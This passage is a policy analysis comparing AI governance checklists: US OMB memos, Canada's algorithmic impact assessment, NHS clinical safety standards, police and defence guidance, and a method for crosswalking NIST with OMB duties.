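The Department of Homeland Security's updated policy goes further. It lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in its directive, including those on prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). OMB's conditions should still apply when the department waives one of the seven practices, but one official can now waive a ban that exists only in the department's directive.

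OMB has since added separate rules for large language models. GovExec (2025) reported that a December 2025 memo requires the models agencies use to prioritise accuracy and objectivity and to acknowledge uncertainty, and that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. Vendors must document how they trained a model and how it scored on tests of accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, and the memo expires after two years. The memo would matter to the benefits agency only if its tool contained a language model, for instance to summarise claims. M-25-21 was still the governing memo in August 2026, when OPM interpreted it.

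### What OMB kept, merged and dropped

OMB's 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, divided important uses into "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. Nine practices applied to both categories, and six more only to rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 has a single category and seven practices.

| M-24-10 practice | In M-25-21 | What changed |
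|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Kept | OMB added a cost analysis and a signature, but removed the advice not to use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks |
| Real-world testing | Kept | Test conditions no longer have to mirror real use "as closely as possible" |
| Independent evaluation | Merged | It is now part of the impact assessment |
| Ongoing monitoring | Kept | The duty now applies "where feasible" |
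| Regular review of risks | Merged | A review at least once a year became a "periodic" one |
| Mitigation of new risks | Merged | It is now a short duty under monitoring |
| Operator training | Kept | OMB removed the reference to automation bias, people's tendency to over-trust a machine |
| Human oversight | Kept | Agencies no longer have to identify decisions that AI may not take alone |
| Public notice in plain language | Dropped | Agencies still publish an inventory of their AI uses |
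| Assessing and reducing disparities between groups | Mostly dropped | The impact assessment still covers data on protected groups and planned measures against unlawful discrimination |
| Consulting affected communities | Weakened | Agencies offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate |
| Monitoring for discrimination | Merged | General monitoring covers possible breaches of civil-rights law |
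| Notifying people harmed by a decision | Dropped | No equivalent duty remains |
| Human review and remedy | Kept | It now applies to safety uses as well |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Dropped | It survives only in pilots, when possible |

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) express surprise that the definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers, the public inventory and the duty to stop non-compliant systems all survived a change of administration. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo and so has some stake in its legacy, but the text of the two memos supports the finding of continuity. OMB also cut the memo from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that they often cannot tell whether a change reflects new policy or only editing for length.

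They think the cuts to the discrimination requirements were deliberate. The cuts could affect people assessed by the benefits tool, which wrongly flags honest claimants who used an interpreter six times as often as other honest claimants. In 2024 the agency had to look for significant disparities between demographic groups and mitigate any that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. Now its monitoring has to identify adverse impacts, including possible breaches of civil-rights law. But Friedler and Selbst point out that the administration no longer accepts "disparate impact" as a form of discrimination. Under that legal theory, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on a protected group. An agency that adopted the administration's view could record the sixfold gap and conclude that it didn't have to fix it.

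M-25-21 also drops the duty to notify claimants. M-24-10 required agencies to tell people when AI had played a part in certain decisions about them, and gave the denial of benefits as an example. Under M-25-21, a claimant may still have a right to appeal, but OMB does not require the agency to disclose that it used AI. The loss of the opt-out makes no difference here, because M-24-10 already exempted systems used solely to detect fraud.

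OMB also shortened the list of uses it presumes to be high-impact, removing election security and many uses in education. A federal education programme that scores students would therefore have to apply the general definition to decide whether the scoring is high-impact.

### Canada's directive

Canada's counterpart to OMB is the Treasury Board. Its Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system used to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive excludes systems still in a test environment and a few independent bodies, such as the Auditor General's office.

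OPM's argument would not work in Canada. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that make or support a decision, so a caseworker's involvement does not exempt the benefits tool. The directive also covers systems that apply rules written by people, which M-25-21 excludes.

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone else named by the head of the department, is responsible for compliance. For every system, the department has to test for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes, consult its lawyers from the concept stage and tell clients how they can challenge a decision. Other duties depend on the system's score on a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

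Staff answer the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. They publish the final results on the government's open-data website, in English and French. They also have to update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### A worked score for the benefits tool

The 28 May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 106 questions. Of these, 65 measure risk and are together worth up to 169 points, while the other 41 measure mitigation and are worth up to 77. The last column below contains invented scores for the benefits tool.

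| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 93 |

The raw score is 93 out of 169, or 55%. The agency then answers the mitigation questions about consultations, data quality, audit trails, recourse and privacy. If it earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% of the raw score. Otherwise, the raw score does not change.

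Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the agency needs 62 points. If it earns exactly 62, its score falls from 55% to 0.85 × 55% = 46.75%, and the tool moves from Level III to Level II.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
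| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | Notice, plus published documentation about the system |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
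| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The approvals come from Friedler and Selbst, and the other duties come from the directive's 2023 text. The Secretariat has since renumbered some clauses and consulted on further amendments, so an official should check the current Appendix C before relying on any cell.

The duty to explain decisions also increases with the level. At Level I the department publishes a general explanation of common results. At Levels III and IV it must give clients an explanation with any decision that denies them a benefit. The official should check the current appendix to see which of these duties applies at Level II.

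After dropping to Level II, the benefits agency no longer has to have a human make the final decision, publish documentation describing the system, give caseworkers a training course or get approval from the head of the department. It still needs a peer review and a plain-language notice, and it must still meet the duties that apply to every system.

### Whether the 15% deduction is sensible

The deduction is defensible because it rewards a department for planning safeguards while the design can still change, when they are easiest to add. It is also fairly small. A raw score between 51% and 58% can fall from Level III to Level II, but a raw score of 65% becomes 55.25% and stays at Level III.

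For a tool near a boundary, though, a single point can change the requirements. The benefits agency must have a human make every final decision if it has 61 mitigation points, but not if it has 62. A point for better records of a consultation, for example, would remove a safeguard that has little to do with consultation. Friedler and Selbst write that, compared with a set of mandatory requirements, a score invites departments to trade one kind of risk or mitigation against another. They suggest that a simple score may make departments more willing to take part, though the requirements would be less consistent.

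The trade is bad for claimants. As long as caseworkers read the files properly, the agency investigates 490 honest people a year. If it used its Level II status to let the tool stop payments by itself, 4,900 honest people would lose their money, at least until they appealed. Good data governance might improve the tool, but it would not help claimants pay their rent while their payments were stopped.

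The directive partly limits this danger, because an agency that removed its caseworkers after launch would have changed how the system works and would have to redo the assessment. The new answers might raise the raw score to 60%, which would be 51% after the deduction and put the system back at Level III. An agency that planned full automation from the start would also answer the questions on that basis.

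A department also answers the questionnaire about its own project, and under the instructions, staff select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets little or no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. For risk questions, however, the rule can make a project look less risky when staff know less about it. If the supplier refused to explain its algorithm and data, and the agency's risk score fell by 10 points as a result, the raw score would be 83 out of 169, or 49%, and the tool would be rated Level II without any mitigation.

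A better rule would let mitigation scores reduce paperwork but keep the requirement for a human decision, and it would give unknown risks the highest score. Until the Treasury Board changes the rules, a careful department can follow the duties for its raw level and treat the deduction as information only, without using it to reduce those duties.

### What the checklists have that general frameworks lack

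An outsider can tell whether either checklist applies to the benefits tool, because OMB's lists fraud detection in government services and Canada's covers any system that supports a decision about a client. The voluntary NIST framework sets no such conditions. Friedler and Selbst add that OMB specifies which effects on people agencies must manage, while NIST lets each organisation identify the risks it cares about.

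Many of the duties can also be checked with yes-or-no questions, such as whether an official signed the impact assessment or whether the Canadian questionnaire is online. The US list is less precise where OMB has written "when appropriate" or "where feasible", as it has for appeals, feedback and monitoring. An agency could decide that an appeal was not appropriate and still claim to comply.

Both governments also set consequences for non-compliance. A US agency must stop using a non-compliant system. A Canadian department may not launch a system without completing the questionnaire and obtaining approval, and the Treasury Board can respond to non-compliance with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. The Board's power is broader but less definite than the automatic US duty to stop using the system.

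Neither government limits the number of wrong flags, so the benefits agency could accept 4,900 a year and comply with either list. Friedler and Selbst explain that OMB's list is mostly about procedure because OMB needs requirements that generalists can check. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, and OMB is unlikely to have experts in all of them. In Canada, a claimant could at least read the agency's answers online. In the United States, M-25-21 requires agencies to publish their AI inventories and summaries of waivers, but not the signed impact assessment.

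## Checklists in health care, policing and defence

OMB writes for agencies that do everything from paying pensions to inspecting aircraft, so the duties it sets have to be general. Single-sector bodies can be more specific because they know which harms to expect. For example, a hospital can plan for notes that omit an allergy, and a police force for a witness who identifies the wrong man. But a detailed checklist may not give anyone the power to refuse a bad system.

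### England's clinical safety standards

Manufacturers that sell software to the National Health Service (NHS) in England have to follow the safety standard DCB0129, and organisations such as hospitals that use the software have to follow DCB0160. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* traces both back to 2009, and the current versions are from 2018. They cover health IT in general, so a hospital uses the same method for an electronic records system and an AI tool.

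The manufacturer and the hospital must each appoint a clinical safety officer, an experienced clinician who oversees the risk assessment and approves the safety documents. Unlike the executive responsible for AI risk under NIST's framework, the officer signs off on a particular product.

The officer works mainly with two documents. A hazard log lists each way the product could hurt a patient, how serious and likely the harm is, and what anyone has done about it. A safety case is the argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clinical Safety*, when NHS England assesses a supplier, it expects the log to follow every hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. A reviewer can therefore see when someone changed a score, for example by lowering it just before launch.

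Manufacturers cannot control every hazard. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, which covers referral information, not AI, identifies 34 potential hazards and has a separate chapter on those left to be managed during implementation. A hospital adds such hazards to its own log, along with any that arise from its staffing or computer systems.

### A missed allergy in a hazard log

Some NHS clinicians use ambient scribes, AI products that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells adopters to assign a clinical safety officer and complete the DCB0160 documents. It gives missing critical information as an example hazard.

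Suppose a hospital uses an AI scribe in 200,000 consultations a year. Patients mention a new allergy in 1% of them, and the scribe leaves out 3% of those allergies. That makes 60 drafts a year with a missing allergy. A doctor who later relied on one of these drafts could prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient and kill them.

The hospital's officer looks up the risk in the NHS matrix, which combines likelihood and consequence into a score from 1 to 5.

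| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

One patient's death counts as major, and several deaths count as catastrophic. Under the usual criteria, a risk scored 5 is unacceptable, and one scored 4 must be reduced. A 3 is undesirable and acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. A 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing it further would outweigh the benefit, and a 1 needs no action.

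The officer's entry might look like this:

| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The scribe leaves a new allergy out of the notes |
| Possible causes | Background noise, an unfamiliar accent or a summarising error |
| Worst credible harm | A fatal allergic reaction in one patient |
| Initial score | Major, medium likelihood: 3 |
| After clinicians start checking every draft | Major, low likelihood: 3 |
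| After the hospital adds a separate allergy prompt | Major, very low likelihood: 2 |
| Evidence | Test results for the prompt, and training records |
| Monitoring | A monthly audit of recordings, drafts and final notes |

If clinicians catch 80% of the omissions when they check the drafts, 12 incomplete notes a year remain and the score is still 3. The hospital then requires clinicians to answer a question about new allergies before they can save the notes. If this catches 90% of the remaining omissions, about one incomplete note a year remains and the officer can justify lowering the score to 2.

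The scores are inexact. In the matrix, "medium" means possible, while "low" means that something could occur but usually will not. Two careful officers could disagree about which word fits 12 incomplete notes a year. The hospital also defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it would under ISO/IEC 42001. The log is still useful because the officer has to name a specific harm and give reasons for lowering the score.

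A random audit sample of 200 consultations would include only about two with a new allergy, so the hospital would do better to pick 200 recordings in which patients mention one. It should then find about six omissions in the drafts, and clinicians should have corrected about five of them. If they had corrected only two, that might mean they had stopped reading the drafts properly, and the officer would need to look at the score again.

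A hospital can do this kind of audit only if it still has the recordings and drafts. NHS England suggests asking how long a product keeps them, and wants hospitals to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also warns that scribes may work less well for people with some accents or speech disorders, so the audit should check those groups separately.

### When an NHS organisation should say no

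An NHS organisation also checks a digital health product against NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* before buying it. The manufacturer fills in a form on clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. It must keep the form up to date for each version of the product. The buyer's specialists then assess the answers, and a suitable senior officer is accountable for each part.

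NHS England introduced a new form in February 2026 with 25% fewer questions, mostly to avoid duplicating other checks. It also no longer requires the clinical safety officer named in the form to have taken NHS Digital's training. This makes the post easier to fill, but buyers lose a simple piece of evidence that the officer knows the method.

Trials need a DTAC assessment too. For ambient scribes, NHS England limits pilots to four months and says hospitals must not use pilots to bypass compliance. These rules are stricter than the US exemption for limited pilots.

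| Document | Who has the duty | Evidence | When to refuse the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 | Manufacturer | Risk-management plan, hazard log, safety case report and a named safety officer | Before adoption, if the manufacturer does not comply |
| DCB0160 | Organisation using the product | Its own hazard log, safety case and monitoring plan, plus a check on the manufacturer | Before launch, if it cannot show that the risks are acceptable |
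| DTAC | Manufacturer completes the form and the buyer assesses it | The form and supporting documents for the exact version | Before a purchase or trial, if the product misses the minimum standards |

The NHS guidance for adopters says that if a technology does not meet the clinical safety standards, "you should not adopt it". But in most cases the hospital itself decides whether the technology meets them.

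NHS England's review of the two standards also explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, so they must take the standards seriously but could depart from them for a good reason. This legal force is weaker than NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* suggests, because it describes compliance as legally required. NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* calls the criteria essential but not legally required.

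Parliament has made a stricter duty possible. A change in force since July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", and since February 2026 the duty can cover IT providers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards, but they do not change the status of the 2018 versions.

A revision of the standards is likely to say more about AI. NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and every group named AI governance as a gap. All of them wanted the standards to remain mandatory, unsurprisingly, since clinical safety officers took part. They also consistently said the ways of enforcing compliance were insufficient, which carries more weight because they were criticising the system they work in. A public consultation, announced on NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* page, closed on 11 September 2026.

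For now, buyers of ambient scribes should not rely too much on NHS England's supplier registry, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. Some scribes may also need approval as medical devices. The UK regulator published guidance on this on 29 July 2026, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

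### British police guidance

British police chiefs have agreed a covenant on AI through the National Police Chiefs' Council, with a companion playbook of practical advice. CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) summarises the covenant. If AI affects the public, a human must make the final decision and there must be a way to stop the system. Forces should also be open by default, be able to explain the AI's output and let a third party examine the system from an "adversarial perspective".

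CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, wrote its guidance for the AI Accountability for Policing and Security (AIPAS) project. The guidance turns 12 principles into eight practical themes, with questions for chief officers, users and oversight bodies. For example, a force should record who is responsible for a system at each stage, from design to decommissioning, and write audit rights and an exit plan into the supplier's contract.

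Some of the questions would work well in a checklist. For example, a chief officer can answer yes or no when asked whether the force has produced a specification of what users need. Answers to others, such as how the force ensures that its data are free of bias, are much harder to mark.

CENTRIC wants police to go beyond "minimum compliance checklists" and adapt as they learn, with independent scrutiny. CENTRIC is right that a force could complete every item on a checklist and still use a bad tool, but an oversight body also needs grounds for refusing one. A chief officer who answered one of CENTRIC's questions poorly would not automatically have to stop using the system. Any legal obligation to stop would have to come from other sources, such as data-protection or equality law.

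### Turning the NIST framework into a police checklist

*Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024), by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), adapts the NIST framework for US police departments that want to try out an AI tool. NAIAC advises the president, and the subcommittee responsible for the paper included a senior Miami police officer, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union and employees of two companies that sell technology to police.

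The department first describes the tool and lists the investigations it may not be used in and the staff who may not use it. It also states whether officers will use the output to justify a search or a warrant. It then sets a baseline (what happens without the tool) and picks the strongest test it can manage from a list of six methods. These range from comparing similar cases to a randomised trial in which officers do not know whether a recommendation came from the AI. Finally, the department decides what to measure, how long the test will run and when to retest.

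Suppose a police department tests a bag scanner at a stadium. Of 10,000 bags, 20 contain weapons. The scanner flags 16 of those and 300 harmless bags. On similar days without the scanner, guards choose 316 bags by eye, search them and find six weapons.

The scanner finds more weapons for the same number of searches, although 95% of the people searched are carrying nothing dangerous. Officers would not know about the four missed weapons unless they also searched some unflagged bags, which the law might not allow. NAIAC recognises that accuracy in the field depends on what later searches can lawfully reveal.

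NAIAC's form helps the department gather evidence for deciding whether to buy the scanner, but it has no pass mark. The form draws on NIST's Map and Measure functions and leaves out the decisions in Manage. The table below matches some of its questions to NIST's outcomes and suggests what the department could add.

| NIST outcome | Question in the field test | Possible addition for the bag scanner |
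|---|---|---|
| Understand the intended use and possible harms (Map 1.1) | Where is the tool off limits, and to whom? | A named commander approves the list and answers for breaches |
| Show performance in realistic conditions (Measure 2.3) | What are the error rates with and without the tool? | The scanner may flag no more than 2% of harmless bags |
| Evaluate fairness and bias (Measure 2.11) | Do error rates differ between groups? | No group's rate may be more than 1.25 times another's |
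| Monitor the system in use (Measure 2.4) | When will the department test it again? | Permission expires after 12 months without a new test |
| Decide whether to go ahead (Manage 1.1) | None | The department may not buy the scanner if it fails any test |

The scanner did better than the guards but fails a 2% limit on false alarms, because it flagged 300 of 9,980 harmless bags, or 3%. The exact limit is debatable, but the department should set it before the test.

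The choice of measure also affects how large a benefit appears. NAIAC cites a study of the Miami Police Department's Real Time Crime Center, which gives investigators rapid access to camera footage and other data. Violent crime cases that used the center had 66% better odds of being cleared, which usually means that police made an arrest. In a city that normally clears 40% of such cases, this would raise the clearance rate to about 52.5%, an increase of about 31% in the number of cases cleared.

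That is a substantial effect, but NAIAC ranks the study's method second-weakest of the six it lists. A department that judged tools only by their clearance rates might favour one that led to more wrongful arrests, so it should also use NAIAC's separate measure of false arrests.

NAIAC recommended that federal agencies publish their test plans and results even if they decide not to use a tool. An agency could skip the test if another agency had already tested the tool for the same use in substantially similar conditions. This would save small agencies a lot of work, though results from a stadium might be of little use to a courthouse.

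In an April 2024 draft, NAIAC considered going much further by asking Congress to make federal grants to local police conditional on field tests for all AI that affects people's rights. The final version, in September, instead offered funding and support, and it described the form as an "example checklist". Its recommendations to OMB also referred to a 2024 memo that OMB has since replaced. NAIAC cannot require local departments to use the form.

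### The Policing Project's draft

The Policing Project at New York University School of Law has drafted an *AI Governance Framework* that is much closer to a binding checklist. The preliminary draft, from December 2025, has 15 sections that state lawmakers could use as a model. The group expects to revise it substantially.

The Policing Project's earlier *Our Framework* details the proposed duties. A police agency would need authorisation for any AI that affects rights or safety, including privately owned systems that it can access. Before approval, the agency would have to show that the tool is fit for its purpose and set out its benefits and costs. A state regulator could suspend a tool if the agency broke the law, and the agency would have to stop using a tool if its benefits no longer justified its costs.

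The regulator could also grant waivers, for instance if an assessment would create an "insurmountable impediment" to critical operations. If human oversight was neither practicable nor useful, the tool would have to meet an exceptionally high performance threshold. The regulator would set that threshold, so even this draft does not specify a number.

Its most distinctive requirement is to tell people accused of crimes about the AI used in their case. For example, a face recognition search might find a man who looks very much like a robber. Detectives show his photograph to a witness, who picks him out because of the resemblance. If the prosecutor then relies on the witness in court without mentioning the search, the man's lawyer has no reason to ask how the police found him or how often the software makes mistakes.

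Under the Policing Project's proposal, prosecutors and investigators would have to disclose the search to the defence. The earlier text also covers people whom police arrest but never prosecute. The supplier would have to show the defence its source code or training data, despite trade-secret law, if that information was relevant to whether a court should admit evidence. A protective order would limit who else could see it. The group cites *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case in which a defendant unsuccessfully challenged the use of a risk score whose method was secret.

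| Document | Who has the duty | Evidence | When to refuse the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police chiefs' covenant | Police forces | Explanations of outputs, and access for outside examination | Forces decide for themselves, within the law |
| AIPAS guidance | Mainly chief officers | Records of purpose, data, responsibilities and decisions | Forces decide for themselves, within the law |
| NAIAC field test | Police department and its researchers | A baseline, a test plan and results | Only if the department adds a pass mark |
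| Policing Project draft | Police agency, overseen by a state regulator | Proof of fitness, a benefit-cost assessment and logs of use | Before approval, or later if the costs outweigh the benefits |

### Defence

The UK Ministry of Defence published the directive part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It turns the ministry's ethical principles into duties for the teams that develop, buy and use AI. The main organisations within defence each appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who has a broader job than a clinical safety officer approving a single product. Teams assess a system's ethical risks and keep evidence throughout its life, and more senior people must approve more serious risks. If nobody with enough authority will accept the risk, the project should not go ahead.

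*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes something similar to a safety case for the US Department of Defense. A programme team would claim that its system can meet its mission goals without unacceptable risk, then break this claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence.

For example, a team might claim that a tool finds at least 90% of the trucks in drone images. The team tests the tool on desert images containing 1,000 trucks, and the tool finds 930. This result supports the claim for deserts but gives little evidence of how the tool performs in forests or snow. The official who approves the system could restrict it to deserts or ask for more tests. The proposal is not binding, and officials would still have to decide how many missed trucks are acceptable.

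Military AI also falls outside many civilian rules. OMB's minimum practices do not apply to national security systems, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The UK's Ministry of Defence can withhold information under freedom-of-information law if releasing it would harm the country's defence, so outsiders will often be unable to see the evidence for a particular system, even though JSP 936 itself is public.

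Some of this secrecy is justified. If the US military published the conditions in which its tool misses trucks, an enemy would know where to hide them. But secrecy would also conceal a weak test, such as one that used only 20 trucks. Police forces face a milder version of the same problem. CENTRIC accepts that they may keep some details confidential for operational security, but it expects them to justify each exception.

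### What the sectors share

Health care, policing and defence have several requirements in common, though some of the policing and defence examples below come from guidance or proposals.

| Requirement | Health care | Policing | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named responsibility | Clinical safety officer for the product | A record of who is responsible at each stage (AIPAS) | Responsible AI Senior Officer (JSP 936) |
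| Defined use | Safety case for a stated use and setting | List of prohibited uses and users (NAIAC) | Claims about a stated mission (US proposal) |
| Risk assessment before use | Scored hazard log (DCB0129 and DCB0160) | Assessment of benefits and costs (Policing Project) | Ethical risk assessment (JSP 936) |
| Evidence after launch | Audits and incident reviews (scribe guidance) | Monitoring and retesting (Policing Project and NAIAC) | Evidence throughout the system's life (JSP 936) |

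Other requirements are specific to one sector because they deal with a particular kind of harm or a particular legal right.

| Requirement | Sector | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer passes its remaining hazards to the hospital | Health care | Some controls depend on local staff and systems |
| Check that the product works with other health systems (DTAC) | Health care | Poor connections can put information in the wrong patient's record |
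| Disclosure of AI use to the accused (Policing Project) | Policing | A defendant needs to be able to challenge how police built the case |
| A judge's warrant for some intrusive uses (Policing Project) | Policing | Tracking someone's movements can reveal much of their private life |
| Legal review of new weapons | Defence | International law restricts the weapons that states may use |

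## How to compare a framework with a checklist

Suppose the benefits agency is a US federal agency, bound by OMB's seven minimum practices, and its supplier follows the NIST framework. The procurement officer wants to know how many of the agency's duties the supplier's work already covers. A crosswalk would show which subjects the two documents share, but the duties under a shared subject may be very different. For example, the crosswalk that NIST hosts pairs its subcategory on appeals (Measure 3.3) with three headings in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001: information for users, external reporting and communication of incidents. None of those headings mentions appeals. A company could do useful work under all three and still give claimants no way to contest a decision.

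To get a real answer, the officer has to break both texts into duties and compare them one at a time.

### Preparing the two texts

The officer begins by saving dated copies of both documents. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is "intended to be a living document". NIST warns that it may update the web pages as new versions come out, so a comparison made from those pages in December might not match what a colleague finds there in March.

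Companion documents need separate entries. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), a security audit of three AI standards, calls one document the NIST framework in some places and its Playbook in others. The two have different contents, so a reader cannot always tell which one a criticism concerns. The ISO crosswalk also has a version problem, because the published standard may differ from the final draft.

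Next, the officer splits each text into single requirements, with one row for each thing that somebody could do or fail to do. NIST's Manage 4.1, for example, puts seven requirements in one sentence. It calls for a monitoring plan with ways to capture users' input, appeal decisions, override the system, decommission it, respond to incidents, recover from them and manage changes. A supplier with an excellent incident plan could tick Manage 4.1 as a whole even if nobody could appeal.

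For every row, the officer records five things:

- the duty-holder, meaning the person or body that must act;
- the trigger, which is the date or event that makes the duty apply;
- the action itself;
- the evidence that would show someone had done it;
- the consequence if nobody does it.

If the text leaves one of these out, the cell stays blank. If the officer filled it with what a sensible organisation would do, the table would show the officer's judgement rather than the document's content. Copying the exact wording into the row lets a second reader check the entry.

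### Matching and coding the requirements

The officer can now build a crosswalk by matching each OMB row to the NIST rows, then each NIST row to the OMB rows. A row may match several others or none. If the officer started only from OMB's list, they would miss anything that NIST covers and OMB does not.

An existing crosswalk saves time, but the officer should check each pair against the source. The crosswalk between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 contains clerical errors. For instance, it lists Govern 5.2 twice with different matches and labels the same ISO item "AI policy" in one place and "Customers" in another.

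Each match then gets one of three codes. A safeguard is omitted if the other document does not mention it. Coverage is thin if the document names the safeguard but does not give enough detail (a duty-holder, a procedure, a deadline or evidence) for an inspector to judge whether the duty has been met. Coverage is full if the document gives enough detail for an inspector to judge this.

Duties qualified by phrases such as "when appropriate" need their own coding rule. It is reasonable to code such a duty as thin unless the duty-holder must record a reason for not acting. Other rules are defensible, but the officer should choose one before coding starts and apply it to both documents.

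A second person should then code a sample without seeing the first person's codes. Suppose they both code the same 40 rows, each marks 30 thin and 10 full, and they agree on 34. Agreement of 85% sounds good, but two people handing out the same codes at random would agree on about 62% of the rows. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

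Here the observed disagreement is 15% and the expected disagreement is 38%, so alpha is about 0.6. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* treats 0.8 as the threshold for high reliability and reports scores between 0.84 and 0.90 for its five researchers on the three standards. A pair who score 0.6 should tighten their definitions and code the sample again.

Those researchers dropped any issue on which they could not agree. An officer buying a tool should keep the rows for such issues, because if two careful readers disagree about what a sentence requires, the agency and its supplier probably will too. Discussing a disagreement can also change how readers code a sentence. A toolkit in the audit, from the UK's data-protection regulator, recommends consulting a data protection officer about the legal basis for using personal data. The researchers first thought nobody could enforce this, but after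 talking to industry experts they accepted that an organisation could document the consultation to prove it had taken place.

The last step is to check whether some other law fills the gap wherever the framework's coverage is thin or missing.

### Three rows for the benefits tool

The table compares NIST's framework with OMB's M-25-21 on three safeguards.

| Safeguard and text | Duty-holder | Trigger | Action | Evidence | Consequence | Code |
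|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal: NIST, Measure 3.3 and Manage 4.1 | Blank | Blank | Set up ways to appeal outcomes, and use them in evaluating the system | A monitoring plan | Blank | Thin |
| Appeal: OMB | The agency | A decision harms someone, "when appropriate" | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal | Records of compliance | Stop using the tool | Thin |
| Shutdown: NIST, Manage 2.4 | Whoever the organisation assigns | Results "inconsistent with intended use" | Replace, disengage or deactivate the system | Blank | Blank | Thin |
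| Shutdown: OMB | The agency | The tool does not meet the minimum practices | Safely stop using it | Records of compliance | Blank | Full |
| Bias testing: NIST, Measure 2.11 | Blank | Blank | Evaluate fairness and bias | Documented results | Blank | Thin |
| Bias testing: OMB | The agency | Before use, then periodically | Assess data on protected groups, and monitor for breaches of civil-rights law | A signed impact assessment | Stop using the tool | Thin |

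OMB's duties are easier to enforce than NIST's in all three rows, but only one row is coded as full. The appeal row is not, because the agency decides when an appeal is appropriate and OMB sets no deadline. A second coder might reasonably code it as full, since the agency must at least stop using a tool that breaks the rule. This kind of disagreement is worth keeping in the table.

Recording the shutdown row as a simple match would hide the fact that the two documents provide for switching the tool off for different reasons. Suppose tired caseworkers again let the number of honest people investigated rise to 1,470 a year. If the agency wrote its limit of 1,000 into its description of the tool's intended use, Manage 2.4 gives it grounds to deactivate the tool. OMB's rule would not by itself require this, provided the agency was monitoring the tool and trying to fix the problem. But OMB's rule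 would require the agency to turn off even a very accurate tool if no official had signed the impact assessment, and Manage 2.4 would not. An agency that wants protection in both cases has to adopt both grounds for shutdown.

NIST's framework covers bias more broadly than OMB's checklist in one respect, because it asks for an evaluation of fairness in general, while OMB now asks mainly about unlawful discrimination. A supplier following Measure 2.11 should find and record the sixfold gap in error rates for claimants who used an interpreter, but an agency could meet OMB's requirements without comparing those rates.

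Canada's directive would receive a full code because it sets a deadline for its bias test (the launch) and makes an official responsible for the test. Like the two US documents, though, it doesn't limit how large a gap may be. A full code means that an inspector could check the duty, but the duty may still be too weak to help the people affected.

### What published comparisons have found

Researchers have published several similar comparisons. They usually compare documents against their own list, such as a list of risks or of stages in a system's life, instead of a government checklist, and their choice of list affects what they find.

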